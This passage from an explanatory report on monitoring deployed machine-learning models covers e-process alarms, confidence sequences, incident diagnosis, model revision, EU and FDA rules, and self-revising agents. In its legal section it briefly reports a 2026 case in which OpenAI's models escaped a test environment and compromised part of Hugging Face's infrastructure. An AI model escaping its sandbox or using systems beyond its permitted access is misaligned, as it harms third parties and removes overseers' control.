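| 450 | Failure | 20.8, so the alarm sounds |

If the third failure had come at case 470, the evidence would have been just under 20 and the program would have kept counting.

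To estimate how long detection takes, it is easier to add logarithms than to multiply. At the feared rate, each case adds on average

$$0.005 \ln 5 + 0.995 \ln\frac{0.995}{0.999} \approx 0.00406$$

to the logarithm of the evidence. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) gives the expected detection time as $\ln(1/\alpha)$ divided by this average, which is 3.00/0.00406, or roughly 740 cases. The formula ignores the fact that the last failure usually carries the evidence well past 20. Allowing for that, the average is about 890.

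If the feared rate is the true one, no other e-process has a higher average log evidence. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of ratio to stop software agents' runs that are going to fail. The method has to estimate the two sets of probabilities from past runs, so it also sets the alarm threshold from past runs instead of relying on $1/\alpha$.

### What rarity does to the delay

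If both rates are a hundred times lower, the team tolerates one failure in 100,000 and fears one in 20,000. A failure still multiplies the evidence by 5, but a success now lowers it by only 0.004%, and the formula gives about 74,000 cases before the alarm sounds. At 1,000 cases a day, that takes more than ten weeks, compared with less than a day at the original rates.

Both alarms sound after about four failures. Better statistics can't reduce that number much, because successes carry almost no information when failures are rare. If each failure would be a death, the team needs an alarm on a more common event, such as near misses.

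The number of failures needed to trigger the alarm depends mostly on the ratio between the failure rate a team fears and the rate it tolerates. A team that tolerates one failure in a million and fears one in 10,000 multiplies its evidence by 100 at each failure, so a single failure triggers the alarm if it comes within about the first 16,000 cases. But that alarm will usually miss a tenfold rise, to one in 100,000.

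The 0.5% alarm can also miss smaller increases. If the failure rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, the evidence shrinks on average, and the alarm will probably never sound. The team can run a second e-process with a feared rate of 0.2% and average the two, since an average of e-processes is also an e-process. Averaging adds about 170 cases to the detection time when the true failure rate is 0.5%, and detecting a rate of 0.2% still takes about 9,500 cases.

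### Long good spells and clustered failures

The evidence shrinks during a long period of good performance. After 10,000 cases at the tolerated rate, it would typically be around 0.00000000004. If the rate then jumped to 0.5%, it would take about 6,000 cases just for the evidence to get back to 1.

A restarting alarm avoids this by treating any value below 1 as 1 before the next case. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, writes the rule as

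$$U_t = G_t \max(1, U_{t-1})$$

where $G_t$ is the factor for the latest case. With a threshold of 20, the example alarm now needs about 640 cases at the feared rate, even after years of good behaviour. The price is a weaker guarantee. A restarting alarm will sooner or later sound by luck, and the theory promises only that the average time to a false alarm is at least as many cases as the threshold. That promise is very cautious: in the example, the average is about 11,500 cases, not 20.

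All these guarantees assume that a healthy system's chance of failing stays within the tolerated rate on every case, whatever happened just before. Five Waymo cars drove into a Phoenix construction zone on the same day. Counting them as five separate failures would have multiplied the evidence by $5^5$ = 3,125. An alarm may be appropriate at that point, but the cluster doesn't prove that the long-run rate has risen, so a team that cares about the rate should again count it as one case.

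*When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) shows how badly such assumptions can fail. In its tests on real forecast streams, restarting detectors of this type sounded an alarm in all 135 runs at every threshold tried. The paper recommends running the exact alarm on data known to be clean and publishing how often it sounds. Late outcomes can also cause false alarms, because failures may arrive before the corresponding successes. A case should therefore enter the count only when its deadline has passed.

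### Tracking the running risk

The example alarm handles only yes-or-no failures. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, which most later work builds on, can track any loss with a known maximum, such as the Brier score. It monitors the *running risk*, the average expected loss over all cases since launch.

Before launch, the team measures the model's loss on a sample with known outcomes and calculates an upper limit $U$ for its true average. After launch, it keeps recalculating a lower limit $L_t$ for the running risk. The alarm sounds when

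$$L_t > U + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the increase the team is willing to accept. The lower limit comes from a *confidence sequence*, a series of limits that are all correct at once with, say, 95% probability. An ordinary confidence interval is reliable at only one sample size. MAPIE, an open-source software library, includes this method.

The running risk responds slowly to late changes. If a model has a 5% error rate for 10,000 cases and then a 15% rate, its running risk won't reach 10% until another 10,000 cases have passed. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every case and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. This again guarantees only a minimum average time between false alarms. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) proves for a related method that smaller increases in loss take longer to detect on average.

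### Monitoring with few outcomes or none

When outcomes are hard to obtain, a second model can predict the size of the first model's errors from the inputs, as Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) show in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*. They flag the cases with the highest predicted errors and sound an alarm when the share of flagged cases rises. They track this share instead of the average predicted error because the second model's predictions are poor, and the share requires only that the model can roughly tell large errors from small ones.

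In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) use a few real outcomes to correct the second model's estimate of the error rate. Suppose that model checks 1,500 answers and judges 8% of them wrong. People check another 100 and find 12 errors, while the second model judges 9 of the same 100 wrong. Its estimate was 3 percentage points too low there, so the corrected estimate is 8% + 3% = 11%. This estimate is right on average however bad the second model is, and it is more precise when the model is good.

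All three methods limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm to a level the team chooses. They differ in what they assume.

| Method | Outcomes needed after launch | Main assumption | Reported delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Podkopaev and Ramdas | Real outcomes for every case counted | Independent cases and a known maximum loss | 200 steps on images and 250 on a language model, in Zhang and colleagues' tests |
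| Zhang and colleagues | A few at each step | The same, with no assumption about the second model's quality | 160 steps on images and 220 on a language model |
| Amoukou and colleagues | None | The second model does not wrongly flag more low-error cases than before launch | About 430 cases on census data |

The first two rows measure the delay from when the running risk passed the acceptable limit, and the third measures it from the start of the shift, so the third isn't directly comparable. Each step in Zhang and colleagues' tests had one case with a real outcome and 15 without, so their method saved 30 to 40 human checks per alarm, a modest but useful reduction. With GPT-4.1 as the second model, the language-model delay fell to about 170 steps. The researchers allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter limit would lengthen all these delays.

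In the image test, the label-free method from *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, which monitors models that keep adapting, never raised an alarm. Amoukou and colleagues' alarm caught only 48% of the harmful shifts in census data from different states and years. Both results suggest that a team should collect at least a few real outcomes.

### Alarms that watch only the inputs

Many commercial monitors compare current inputs with the training data and sound an alarm when they differ. Cao took a model that predicts incomes, trained on Californian census data, and tested it in two other places where the average inputs differed from California's by similar amounts. Its error fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in Washington, DC, and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. An alarm sensitive enough to go off in South Dakota would probably have gone off in DC too, even though the model did better there than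 in California.

People are also bad at guessing which input changes matter. Podkopaev and Ramdas altered images of handwritten digits in several ways and tested a network that recognizes them. Shifting the digit within the frame looked most harmless to them, but it was the only change that consistently and seriously hurt the network's performance.

An alarm on inputs, like other proxy signals, also makes the opposite and worse mistake of missing fraudsters whose payments look honest. Ginart, Zhang and Zou (2021), in *MLDEMON*, concluded that input drift is neither necessary nor sufficient for a loss of accuracy. Their system asks experts for more outcomes when inputs look unusual, but keeps asking at a minimum rate when they look normal.

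Cao takes the same approach and works out how much delay it can avoid. If a program checks the outcome of every 100th case, a change just after a check goes unseen for 99 cases. Cao proves that in the worst case no rule that uses only past outcomes to decide when to check can avoid a delay of roughly this length, but that a rule that also watches inputs can, provided the harmful change affects the inputs. The alarm still depends only on real outcomes, so DC would not set it off. However, a harmless shift can make the program request nearly every outcome.

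### Why a capped loss hides the worst errors

Running-risk methods need a maximum loss because, without one, a single enormous loss missing from a finite sample could change the average by any amount. Podkopaev and Ramdas name financial losses and the logarithmic score as examples their method can't handle directly. A team can cap these losses, but the capped values no longer show how large the most harmful errors are.

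In the earlier example, half of Model B's mean error of 1 minute came from ten errors of 5,000 minutes in 100,000 forecasts. Capping each error at 60 minutes lowers the mean to 0.506 minutes, and those ten errors then contribute about 1% of it. The capped mean that the monitor tracks would stay the same even if each of the ten errors grew to a month.

A cap of 5,000 minutes keeps the errors but makes the monitor nearly useless. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard way to calculate margins of error, gives a margin of 19 minutes around the mean even after all 100,000 forecasts. Tighter methods exist, but their margins also widen as the cap rises.

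Watching the high-impact failures separately works better, because they can be treated as yes-or-no events, which need no cap. The team could count every error over 1,000 minutes, accept a rate of one in 100,000, and set the alarm to detect a rate of one in 10,000, which is model B's actual rate. Each such error multiplies the evidence by 10, and the formula gives a detection time of about 21,000 forecasts, in which model B would make about two such errors. A second alarm for errors over an hour would catch milder trouble earlier. Failures that should never happen don't need an e-process, because the first one should start an investigation.

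### Choosing the threshold

A threshold of 20 is only a convention. To choose a better one, the team needs to know how much harm a false alarm does, how much harm each case of delay does, and roughly how often the system really goes wrong.

Suppose the restarting alarm uses rates of 0.1% and 0.5%, a false alarm costs $2,000 in staff time, a failure costs $5,000, and the failure rate jumps about once in a million cases. After a jump, the failure rate is 0.4 percentage points above what the team tolerates, so each case of delay costs an average of 0.004 × $5,000 = $20.

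| Threshold | Cases between false alarms | Delay after a jump | False alarms, per million cases | Delay, per million cases | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 11,500 | 640 | $174,000 | $13,000 | $187,000 |
| 100 | 70,000 | 1,040 | $29,000 | $21,000 | $50,000 |
| 1,000 | 700,000 | 1,600 | $3,000 | $32,000 | $35,000 |
| 10,000 | 7 million | 2,170 | $300 | $43,000 | $43,000 |

The best of these thresholds is 1,000, or 100 if each failure cost $50,000. Raising the threshold tenfold makes false alarms about ten times rarer and adds only about 570 cases of delay, so it makes sense to choose a higher threshold when in doubt about a frequent, cheap failure. The same increase adds much more delay for rare failures, reaching 57,000 cases when both rates are a hundred times lower.

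Running more alarms raises the chance of a false one. If a team runs 50 non-restarting alarms at a threshold of 20, one for each city or type of failure, the chance that at least one sounds by luck could be as high as 92% if they are independent. Multiplying the threshold by the number of alarms, to 1,000, brings that chance back to 5% at most, even if they are not independent. In the example, this delays each alarm by about 960 cases. Alarms for unimportant things therefore delay the few that matter, and the team may do better to delete some of them.

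The $2,000 should include more than the cost of an engineer's afternoon. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) found 15 sources that describe poor alerts and badly chosen thresholds as a problem, partly because staff who see too many false alarms stop reacting to real ones.

### Whether monitoring helps anyone

Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 academic papers, company websites and other sources on monitoring machine learning systems in use. Of these, 78 presented a method or a tool:

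| Evidence that it works | Sources |
| --- | --- |
| No formal evaluation | 45 |
| Offline or controlled evaluation | 24 |
| Evaluation in a live system | 9 |

Forty-two of the 45 without an evaluation came from outside the academic literature, mostly from the websites of companies that sell monitoring tools. One of those companies, Sentry, advertises 20–30% faster incident resolution, but the review lists this as a claim, not a tested result.

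Even the evaluated methods were mostly tested on whether they could detect a change or run quickly enough. Few studies measured whether users came to less harm or the business did better. An alarm that passes every statistical test can still make no difference, because somebody has to find what caused it. Finding the cause was the difficulty mentioned most often, in 31 sources.

Monitoring may still be useful despite the lack of studies, and some companies may have good results they have never published. But the guarantees in this section cover only false alarms, so they don't show whether monitoring has benefits. A company with many similar sites could measure the benefit by introducing a new alarm at a randomly chosen half of them first and comparing how much harm occurs in each half.

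## Responding to an alarm and revising the model

Suppose a hospital's model gives a patient a 1% chance of needing intensive care within a day, and the patient is in intensive care that night. There are five possible explanations. Someone may have recorded the outcome wrongly, or the model may have received a bad input. The forecast may have been sound and the patient unlucky. The world may have changed since training, or the model may always have been wrong about such patients. Each needs a different response, and changing the model would be a mistake in the first three cases.

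### Finding the cause of a bad miss

It makes sense to check the explanations in that order, because the early checks are cheap and the later ones rely on clean data.

| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong outcome | A second person applies the resolution rule to the chart without seeing the forecast | The second person reaches a different outcome |
| Broken input | Compare the stored inputs with the original readings, and rerun the same model version on the corrected values | The forecast changes a lot, for example from 1% to 30% |
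| Bad luck | Count the outcomes of all similar patients with forecasts near 1% | About 1% of them needed intensive care |
| Changed world | Run the model on similar patients from before launch and from recent months | The forecasts fit the old patients but not the recent ones |
| Wrong model | The same comparison | The forecasts fit neither group |

Wrongly recorded outcomes are most misleading when forecasts are very confident. Suppose the model correctly gives each of 100,000 patients a one-in-10,000 chance of needing intensive care, and clerks wrongly record an intensive care stay for one patient in 1,000. The records will show about 110 stays, of which about 100 will be clerical mistakes.

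The rerun should start with the inputs exactly as stored. If the model doesn't return 1% again, the prediction record has the wrong inputs or model version, and the team has to correct that first.

The check for bad luck depends on which patients count as similar. Someone who already knows the case can always find a narrow group for which the forecasts look bad, such as left-handed patients admitted on a Tuesday. A suspicion about a group therefore needs to be tested on patients other than those whose outcomes prompted it.

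If the world has changed, the team also needs to know how. The inputs may have changed, or the way they relate to outcomes. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) also describes *label shift*, in which the outcome becomes more or less common but the patients who have it look the same as before. For example, flu becomes more common in winter, but patients with flu have the same symptoms.

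A label shift is the easiest to repair, because the team can correct every forecast with one multiplication. If $\pi$ is the old share of patients with flu and $\pi'$ the new one, a forecast $p$ becomes $p'$, where

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

If flu rises from 5% to 15% of patients, the last factor is about 3.35, and a forecast of 10% becomes 27%.

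Dolin and colleagues would test for a shift first, then for worse performance, and then look for the patients most affected. That order suits routine monitoring. After a known miss, the team should keep looking even if it finds no shift, because the model may have been wrong from the start.

### How much one surprise should count

Suppose past audits suggest a 5% chance that the model is badly wrong about patients like this one, so that their true risk is 20% instead of 1%. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of a fault by how much better the fault explains the event:

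$$\frac{0.05}{0.95} \times \frac{0.20}{0.01} \approx 1.05$$

The team noticed this patient because of the outcome, so the calculation of the chance of a fault has to include the similar patients who did well. The rise from 5% to 51% would be right only if the team had picked the patient before knowing the outcome.

Say there were 40 similar patients with 1% forecasts, and the other 39 did not need intensive care. Each of those 39 multiplies the odds of this fault by 0.80/0.99, or about 0.81. All 40 patients together multiply the odds by about 0.005, and the chance of this fault falls to 0.03%.

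A milder fault is much harder to rule out. If the alternative is that the true risk is 3%, the results from the 40 patients multiply the odds of a fault by $3 \times (0.97/0.99)^{39} \approx 1.35$, which raises its probability only from 5% to 6.6%.

One event can still be decisive if the forecast was confident enough. If the model had given each of the 40 patients a one-in-a-million chance, the same record would raise the probability of the milder fault from 5% to 99.8%, assuming the outcome was not a clerical mistake.

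A team can have good reason to act long before it is sure. Suppose the milder fault would cause $200,000 of harm a month, and a nurse could prevent that harm by checking low-risk patients for $5,000 a month. The checks are worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above 2.5%. They were already worthwhile before the miss, when that chance was 5%, and the miss only drew attention to them. Retraining should require stronger evidence, since a bad retraining can harm patients whose forecasts were fine.

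### Choosing a revision

The times and amounts of data in this table are rough and vary a lot between systems.

| Revision | Time to take effect | New outcomes needed | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restrict use, or hand cases to people | Minutes to hours | None | Too few people, or people who do worse than the model |
| Roll back to the previous version | Minutes to hours | None | Old faults return |
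| Add a rule | Hours to days | A few failures, and many ordinary cases to test it on | The rule covers too little, or fires when it shouldn't |
| Recalibrate | Days | Hundreds, including dozens of events | Cases with the same forecast stay mixed together |
| Retrain | Days to weeks | Often thousands | The model loses old skills or learns from distorted outcomes |
| Change the model's structure | Weeks to months | Often thousands, and perhaps a new input | New kinds of failure |

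Restricting use, as Waymo did when it suspended freeway trips, allows time for the other responses. It requires a working fallback, such as enough nurses to watch the patients the model no longer covers.

Rolling back helps only if an update introduced the fault. The team can check this in minutes by running the previous version on the inputs that caused the failure.

Recalibration usually means fitting two numbers, $a$ and $b$, in

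$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a + b \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Recalibration can correct forecasts that are generally too high, too low or too extreme, but it does little for rare, serious failures. Suppose a model forecasts a 1% risk of needing intensive care for each of 10,000 patients. The forecast is right for 9,900 of them, but the other 100 take a drug that raises their risk to 50%. About 149 of the 10,000 will need intensive care, so recalibration raises everyone's forecast from 1% to 1.5%, and the 100 patients on the drug still look safe. A rule that sends everyone on that drug to a doctor would catch all 100.

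Retraining may not improve the forecasts for a group of 100 patients, because they contribute very little to an average loss over a million records. The team can give these patients more weight, but it has to include the ones who stayed well, or the model will learn to exaggerate the risk.

Some faults require a change in what the model can represent. Google could not give carpool drivers accurate arrival times until it made separate estimates for their lanes. Its earthquake system probably needed more than ten seconds of data from each large earthquake, which more training on ten-second recordings would not have provided.

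### How revisions go wrong

After a frightening miss, a team may rely too heavily on the latest cases. If the true failure rate is 1%, an estimate from the last 20 cases will be 0% about 82% of the time and at least 5% the rest of the time. A team that revises its model to match will alternate between underestimating the risk and overreacting to it. If the estimate is instead based on 1,000 earlier cases with 10 failures, one more failure should raise it only from 1% to 1.1%.

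Retraining on recent data can also make a model worse at cases it used to handle well, which is called *catastrophic forgetting*. Training adjusts the same internal numbers for every task, so if the new data contain no summer patients, nothing prevents those changes from making summer forecasts worse. The average error rate can hide this. Suppose a revision cuts the error rate from 10% to 8% on 95% of cases and raises it from 10% to 30% on the rest. The overall rate still falls to 9.1%. Mixing old cases into the new training data reduces forgetting, and testing each old skill separately shows whether any remains.

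The model may also have influenced the outcomes used to retrain it, as when patients stayed well because an alert got them treated. An incident adds to this distortion because staff watch similar patients more closely for months afterwards.

Luck can make a useless revision look effective. If 50 hospitals each miss an average of ten patients a month, the worst hospital in any month will typically miss about 18 by chance, and about ten the month after. If its managers revised the model in between, they will probably credit the revision with a 44% improvement. They could catch the mistake by comparing their hospital with others that had an equally bad month and changed nothing.

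The last danger is fixing only the case everyone has seen. Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after the company said it had deployed a fix, and a language model that refuses a harmful request may still answer a paraphrase of it. Someone outside the repair team can test for this by writing variants of the failure and keeping them hidden until the repair is finished. If the repaired model passes all 30 variants in such a test, the 95% bound used earlier for clean tests still allows a failure rate of almost 10% on similar variants.

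### Checks before release

Engineers should first test a revised model on past failures that they did not use to revise it. Google's re-run of the 2023 earthquake did not meet this condition. The test also has to include ordinary cases, because otherwise a model that always raises an alarm would pass.

Next, the new version can run beside the old one in what engineers call a *shadow run*, while staff continue to see only the old version's forecasts. Suppose the two versions agree about whether to raise an alert for 29,400 of 30,000 patients. Any difference in their performance comes from the other 600. If 65 of those needed intensive care, and the new version flagged 40 of them and the old version the other 25, the new one looks better. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 8% of the time. The records of the 25 patients whom only the old version flagged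 are worth reading individually, because the revision may have created a new kind of miss.

The comparison is also biased towards the new version, because only the old version's alerts can lead to treatment that makes a correct alert look like a false alarm.

A *staged rollout* then gives the new version a small, randomly chosen share of real cases and increases it in steps. For a system that makes 100,000 forecasts a day and learns the outcomes quickly, the stages might look like this:

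| Share of cases | Days | Forecasts | Failure rate with a 95% chance of showing up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 3 | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | 3 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 6 | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

A new flaw that affects one case in 1,000 would cause about 100 failures on the first day of a full release, but only about one a day in the first stage of a staged release. A flaw that affects one case in a million has about a 72% chance of getting through all three stages unseen. If outcomes take a month to arrive, each stage has to last at least a month longer, so it helps to look for near misses that show up sooner.

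Before release, the team should also write down how much it expects the revision to help, and in which cases. After ten revisions, it can compare these predictions with the results to see how often its revisions work.

### Models that update themselves

These checks assume that a version stays the same long enough to test, but some models change continuously. In *test-time adaptation*, a model adjusts itself to each new batch of inputs without using any outcomes. One well-known method, TENT, changes the model to make its answers more confident. This often helps when images become blurred or noisy, but it can make the model worse without any outward sign.

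*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* extends Podkopaev and Ramdas's alarm to such models. Each batch counts towards the running risk with the loss of the version in use at the time:

$$\bar{R}_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t} R_k(p_k)$$

$p_k$ is the model version for batch $k$, and $R_k(p_k)$ is its expected loss on that batch. The alarm compares the average of these losses with the original model's loss before launch, plus a tolerance.

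It is essential to compare every version with the original model. Suppose each update adds half a percentage point to the error rate and the tolerance is five points. If the team compared each version only with the one before it, the alarm would never sound. When the team compares each version with the original, the running average of the increase passes the tolerance after 20 updates, when the current version is already ten points worse.

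With no outcomes available, the method uses the model's own uncertainty, which is 1 minus the probability of its top answer. It flags every answer whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Some flagged answers are right, and the team knows from labelled cases before launch what share of all answers these were. Subtracting that share from the share flagged now gives a lower limit on the error rate. If 30% of answers are now flagged, and 8% were flagged but right before launch, the error rate is at least about 22%. This holds only if the share of answers that are flagged but right has risen by no more than the current share that are wrong but not flagged.

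A fixed threshold would fail because TENT makes the model more confident, so fewer answers would exceed the threshold. After each update, the method therefore runs the updated model on the same 1,000 labelled cases from before launch and picks the threshold that best separates wrong answers from right ones.

The researchers tested several adaptation methods with a tolerance of five percentage points and a false-alarm limit of 20%. The alarm stayed silent on ordinary photographs and on satellite images where the error rate rose but remained tolerable. It sounded in fewer than 25 steps for every method on photographs with severe noise. The researchers also made TENT update far too aggressively, until the model gave every image the same label. The alarm sounded shortly after the error rate passed the tolerated level.

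For methods that adapt only the model's last layer, the alarm failed under severe shifts because uncertainty was a poor guide, and the researchers had to use a different signal. Nobody can confirm the method's main assumption without real outcomes, which is another reason to collect a few. A team can also score every new version on the fixed labelled cases and block any that does badly. This detects when updates have damaged the model, but not when the world has changed.

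### What the law requires

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, under a written monitoring plan. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, education and law enforcement, and safety parts of some regulated products. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template for the monitoring plan.

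Providers must also report serious incidents. SpringLex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* reproduces the definition, and the European Commission's *Article 73* sets the deadlines. These start when the provider or the organisation using the system learns of the incident.

| Incident | Latest report |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
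| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The definition covers incidents that led to harm or a breach of rights, so it excludes most near misses. For medical devices, the article covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because device law has its own reporting rules.

After reporting the problem, the provider has to investigate and correct it. During the investigation, it must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A team should therefore save an exact copy of the model, its settings and the inputs before rolling back or retraining the model.

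It is unclear whether these duties bind anyone yet. An amending law published on EUR-Lex took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the main high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The postponement does not mention the chapter on monitoring and incident reports, and Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists those duties as applicable since 2 August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system and the requirements that monitoring is meant to check were both postponed, so a provider could argue that the duties have nothing to apply to until those rules take effect. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reports that by late July the Commission had not published its final guidance on incidents, which was due in August 2025.

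Under the amended Act, systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly. A large repair could bring an old system under the full rules, which gives its provider a reason to prefer small patches.

General-purpose models have separate rules. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) discusses a July 2026 case in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office. The article argues that the Act required a report in this case but may not in future ones.

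In the United States, a significant change to an AI medical device can require a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A law passed in December 2022 lets a company avoid that review by having the FDA approve a *predetermined change control plan* in advance. Under FDA guidance from December 2024, the plan describes the intended changes, explains how the company will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. A company could then retrain a model every year within agreed limits, but an unexpected failure may need a repair that the plan doesn't cover.

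The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025), open from 30 September to 1 December, asked how companies monitor devices in use, including what triggers a closer evaluation and how companies define and respond to worse performance. The request created no new duty. It notes that developers evaluate many devices mainly with past data or fixed benchmarks, which aren't designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions.

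Dolin and colleagues, citing an earlier review, report that only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools include a plan for surveillance after deployment. The true share could be higher, because some companies may have plans that a reviewer could not find. Having a plan also doesn't prove that anyone follows it.

### What an outside reviewer should ask to see

A written policy is easy to produce after the fact. A reviewer will learn more from records that the company could not have prepared for the visit:

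- The full history of one serious miss that the reviewer picks, from the stored forecast to the decision about what to change. The company should be able to rerun the old version and get the same forecast.
- Every alarm from the past year, including those that staff dismissed, with the reason and the time until someone restricted the system or closed the case.
- The expected and actual effect of each revision. If every revision met expectations, the company probably wrote the expectations afterwards.
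- Error rates for each important group of cases before and after the latest revision, starting with the groups that got worse.
- Results on failure variants that the repair team had not seen, and on ordinary cases from the same test.
- The date of the last rollback drill and how long it took.
- The number of forecasts that still have no outcome, and how that number has changed.
- For a model that updates itself, the fixed reference that the alarm uses and the score of every version on the same labelled cases.

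## Agents that revise their own world model

Some software agents now diagnose their own faults and decide what to change, as people did in the previous section. Chu and colleagues call such agents evolvers. Each agent uses a language model to choose actions, such as opening a door in a game or updating a record in an office database. It predicts the result before it acts, then revises a stored model of its surroundings if the actual result differs. In most of these systems the language model itself never changes, so an engineer can read what the agent has learned and delete anything that is wrong.

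An agent has to make its prediction before it acts, because a language model that has already seen a result can easily explain why it should have been expected. The agent in *WMLLM* (2026) searches for better solutions to optimization problems, and has to predict how each candidate will perform before submitting it for evaluation.

### From a surprise to a rule

*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to make a chemical, compound X. The language model predicts that X will survive up to 120 °C, so the agent heats it to 100 °C, and it decomposes. The system then looks for a fact about X that would also help with storing, shipping or analysing it, because a note such as "use a lower temperature" would help only with this task.

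It writes each possible fact as a hypothesis of the form

$$H := (C \land A \Rightarrow Y)$$

which means that under condition $C$, action $A$ gives the observable result $Y$. One hypothesis might be that if the sample is compound X, heating it above about 80 °C decomposes it. But the heating time or the vessel could also be to blame, so EvoBelief can keep several rival hypotheses until the evidence separates them.

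Evidence can come from ordinary work, as when a later task happens to heat X again, or from an experiment. The agent runs an experiment only if the result could change what it does next and no existing rule answers the question. Before the experiment starts, EvoBelief sets which results will count for and against each hypothesis. If the condition did not hold or the result is unclear, the test does not count for or against any hypothesis.

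The evidence determines what the agent may do with a hypothesis. The last three examples in this table are invented.

| Status | Evidence | Example | Permitted use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hypothesis | A surprise, or an unknown that matters for a decision | One batch of X decomposes | Can prompt an experiment |
| Validated rule | Support from at least two episodes and two different objects | A different batch decomposes in a later episode | Can change predictions and plans |
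| Narrowed rule | A counterexample, with enough support left elsewhere | X survives in a sealed vessel | Applies only to open vessels |
| Demoted rule | Too little support left | Only one of the supporting results still stands | None, but later support can restore it |
| Retired rule | Repeated counterexamples and no support left | Several batches survive, and no supporting result still stands | None |

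Results that the rule itself brought about don't count as independent support. If the agent keeps X below 80 °C because of the rule and X stays intact, that doesn't show what would have happened at 100 °C. The sepsis alert that leads to antibiotics has the same problem. EvoBelief also keeps a log that it can add to but not rewrite, so an engineer can trace each change in a rule's status to the observations behind it.

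### Household tasks

Compound X is only an illustration, and the main tests used simulations, including ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household chores. Wang and colleagues compared EvoBelief with a version of the agent that makes predictions but has no learned rules. They also tested WorldEvolver, the system from *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026). WorldEvolver records what the agent saw, what it did and what it saw next, turns its prediction errors into written advice, and shows the agent only predictions with high enough confidence.

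Each system tried the same 134 tasks once, in the same order. In half of the runs, the agent could also look up relevant transitions from earlier tasks.

| Language model and memory | No learned rules | WorldEvolver | EvoBelief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no memory | 42.5% | 35.1% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5.4, no memory | 44.8% | 61.9% | 76.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, with memory | 57.5% | 59.0% | 68.7% |
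| GPT-5.4, with memory | 55.2% | 72.4% | 76.9% |

Luck can't explain the gains made without memory. With Haiku, EvoBelief solved 34 tasks that the version without rules failed, and the reverse happened on only two. In one of the 34, the agent had to cool a mug. The version without rules tried to use the fridge from across the kitchen, got the reply "Nothing happens" and never recovered. EvoBelief had learned from its experience with bread and a lettuce that cooling works only when the agent stands at the open fridge, and it finished the task in ten decisions.

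EvoBelief's advantage over WorldEvolver is less certain. With GPT-5.4 and memory, it was 4.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance. On ScienceWorld, a text game of school science experiments, EvoBelief scored 4 to 12 points higher in all four comparisons, but none of the differences was statistically significant at the 5% level. So there is good evidence that an agent benefits from learning how its surroundings work, but weaker evidence that it needs EvoBelief's rules to do so.

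### A key that stops working

In another test, researchers changed the environment without telling the agent. In a two-room grid game called MiniGrid, the agent has 24 steps to unlock a door and lift a box in the far room. The blue key works for 20 episodes, and then only the green key works. The main versions of the game add another odd requirement, such as closing the door before lifting the box.

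On layouts the researchers had not used during development, EvoBelief solved 63% of episodes before the switch and 76% after it. The agent without rules solved 2.5% and 0%. Its scores are low because the researchers designed the games to contradict what language models expect. In a milder version of the games without the extra requirement, the agent without rules solved about half of episodes and EvoBelief about 80%.

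In one recorded run, the agent's blue-key rule failed in episodes 21 and 22, and those two failures were enough to remove it. The agent went back to experimenting, succeeded again in episode 24 and validated a green-key rule in episode 26. Without experiments, the success rate in the main versions fell from 79% to 0.4%.

Requiring independent support for a rule made no clear difference. The agent solved 68.3% of episodes when it could use a rule after a single supporting observation, compared with 69.6% for the full system. The researchers report this as a null result and note that in this game the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. The requirement may matter more where outcomes are partly random, which this test did not cover.

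### A hidden law, and a rule wrongly retired

In the Reactor Lab task, the agent has to tune a reactor to within 2 Hz of a frequency that depends on some property of a crystal. It doesn't know the property or the formula. EvoBelief measured crystals, fitted rival formulas and used the surviving one to predict the frequency for a crystal it had not yet tried. In one case the formula, 99.01 times the density plus 102.24, predicted 6,172.69 Hz for the new crystal, and the reactor started at 6,173 Hz.

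EvoBelief completed 10 of 12 normal versions of the task and 7 of 12 harder ones. WorldEvolver and two other agents completed none. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of testing rules, because EvoBelief's setup for this task also included code for fitting formulas and carrying out experiments.

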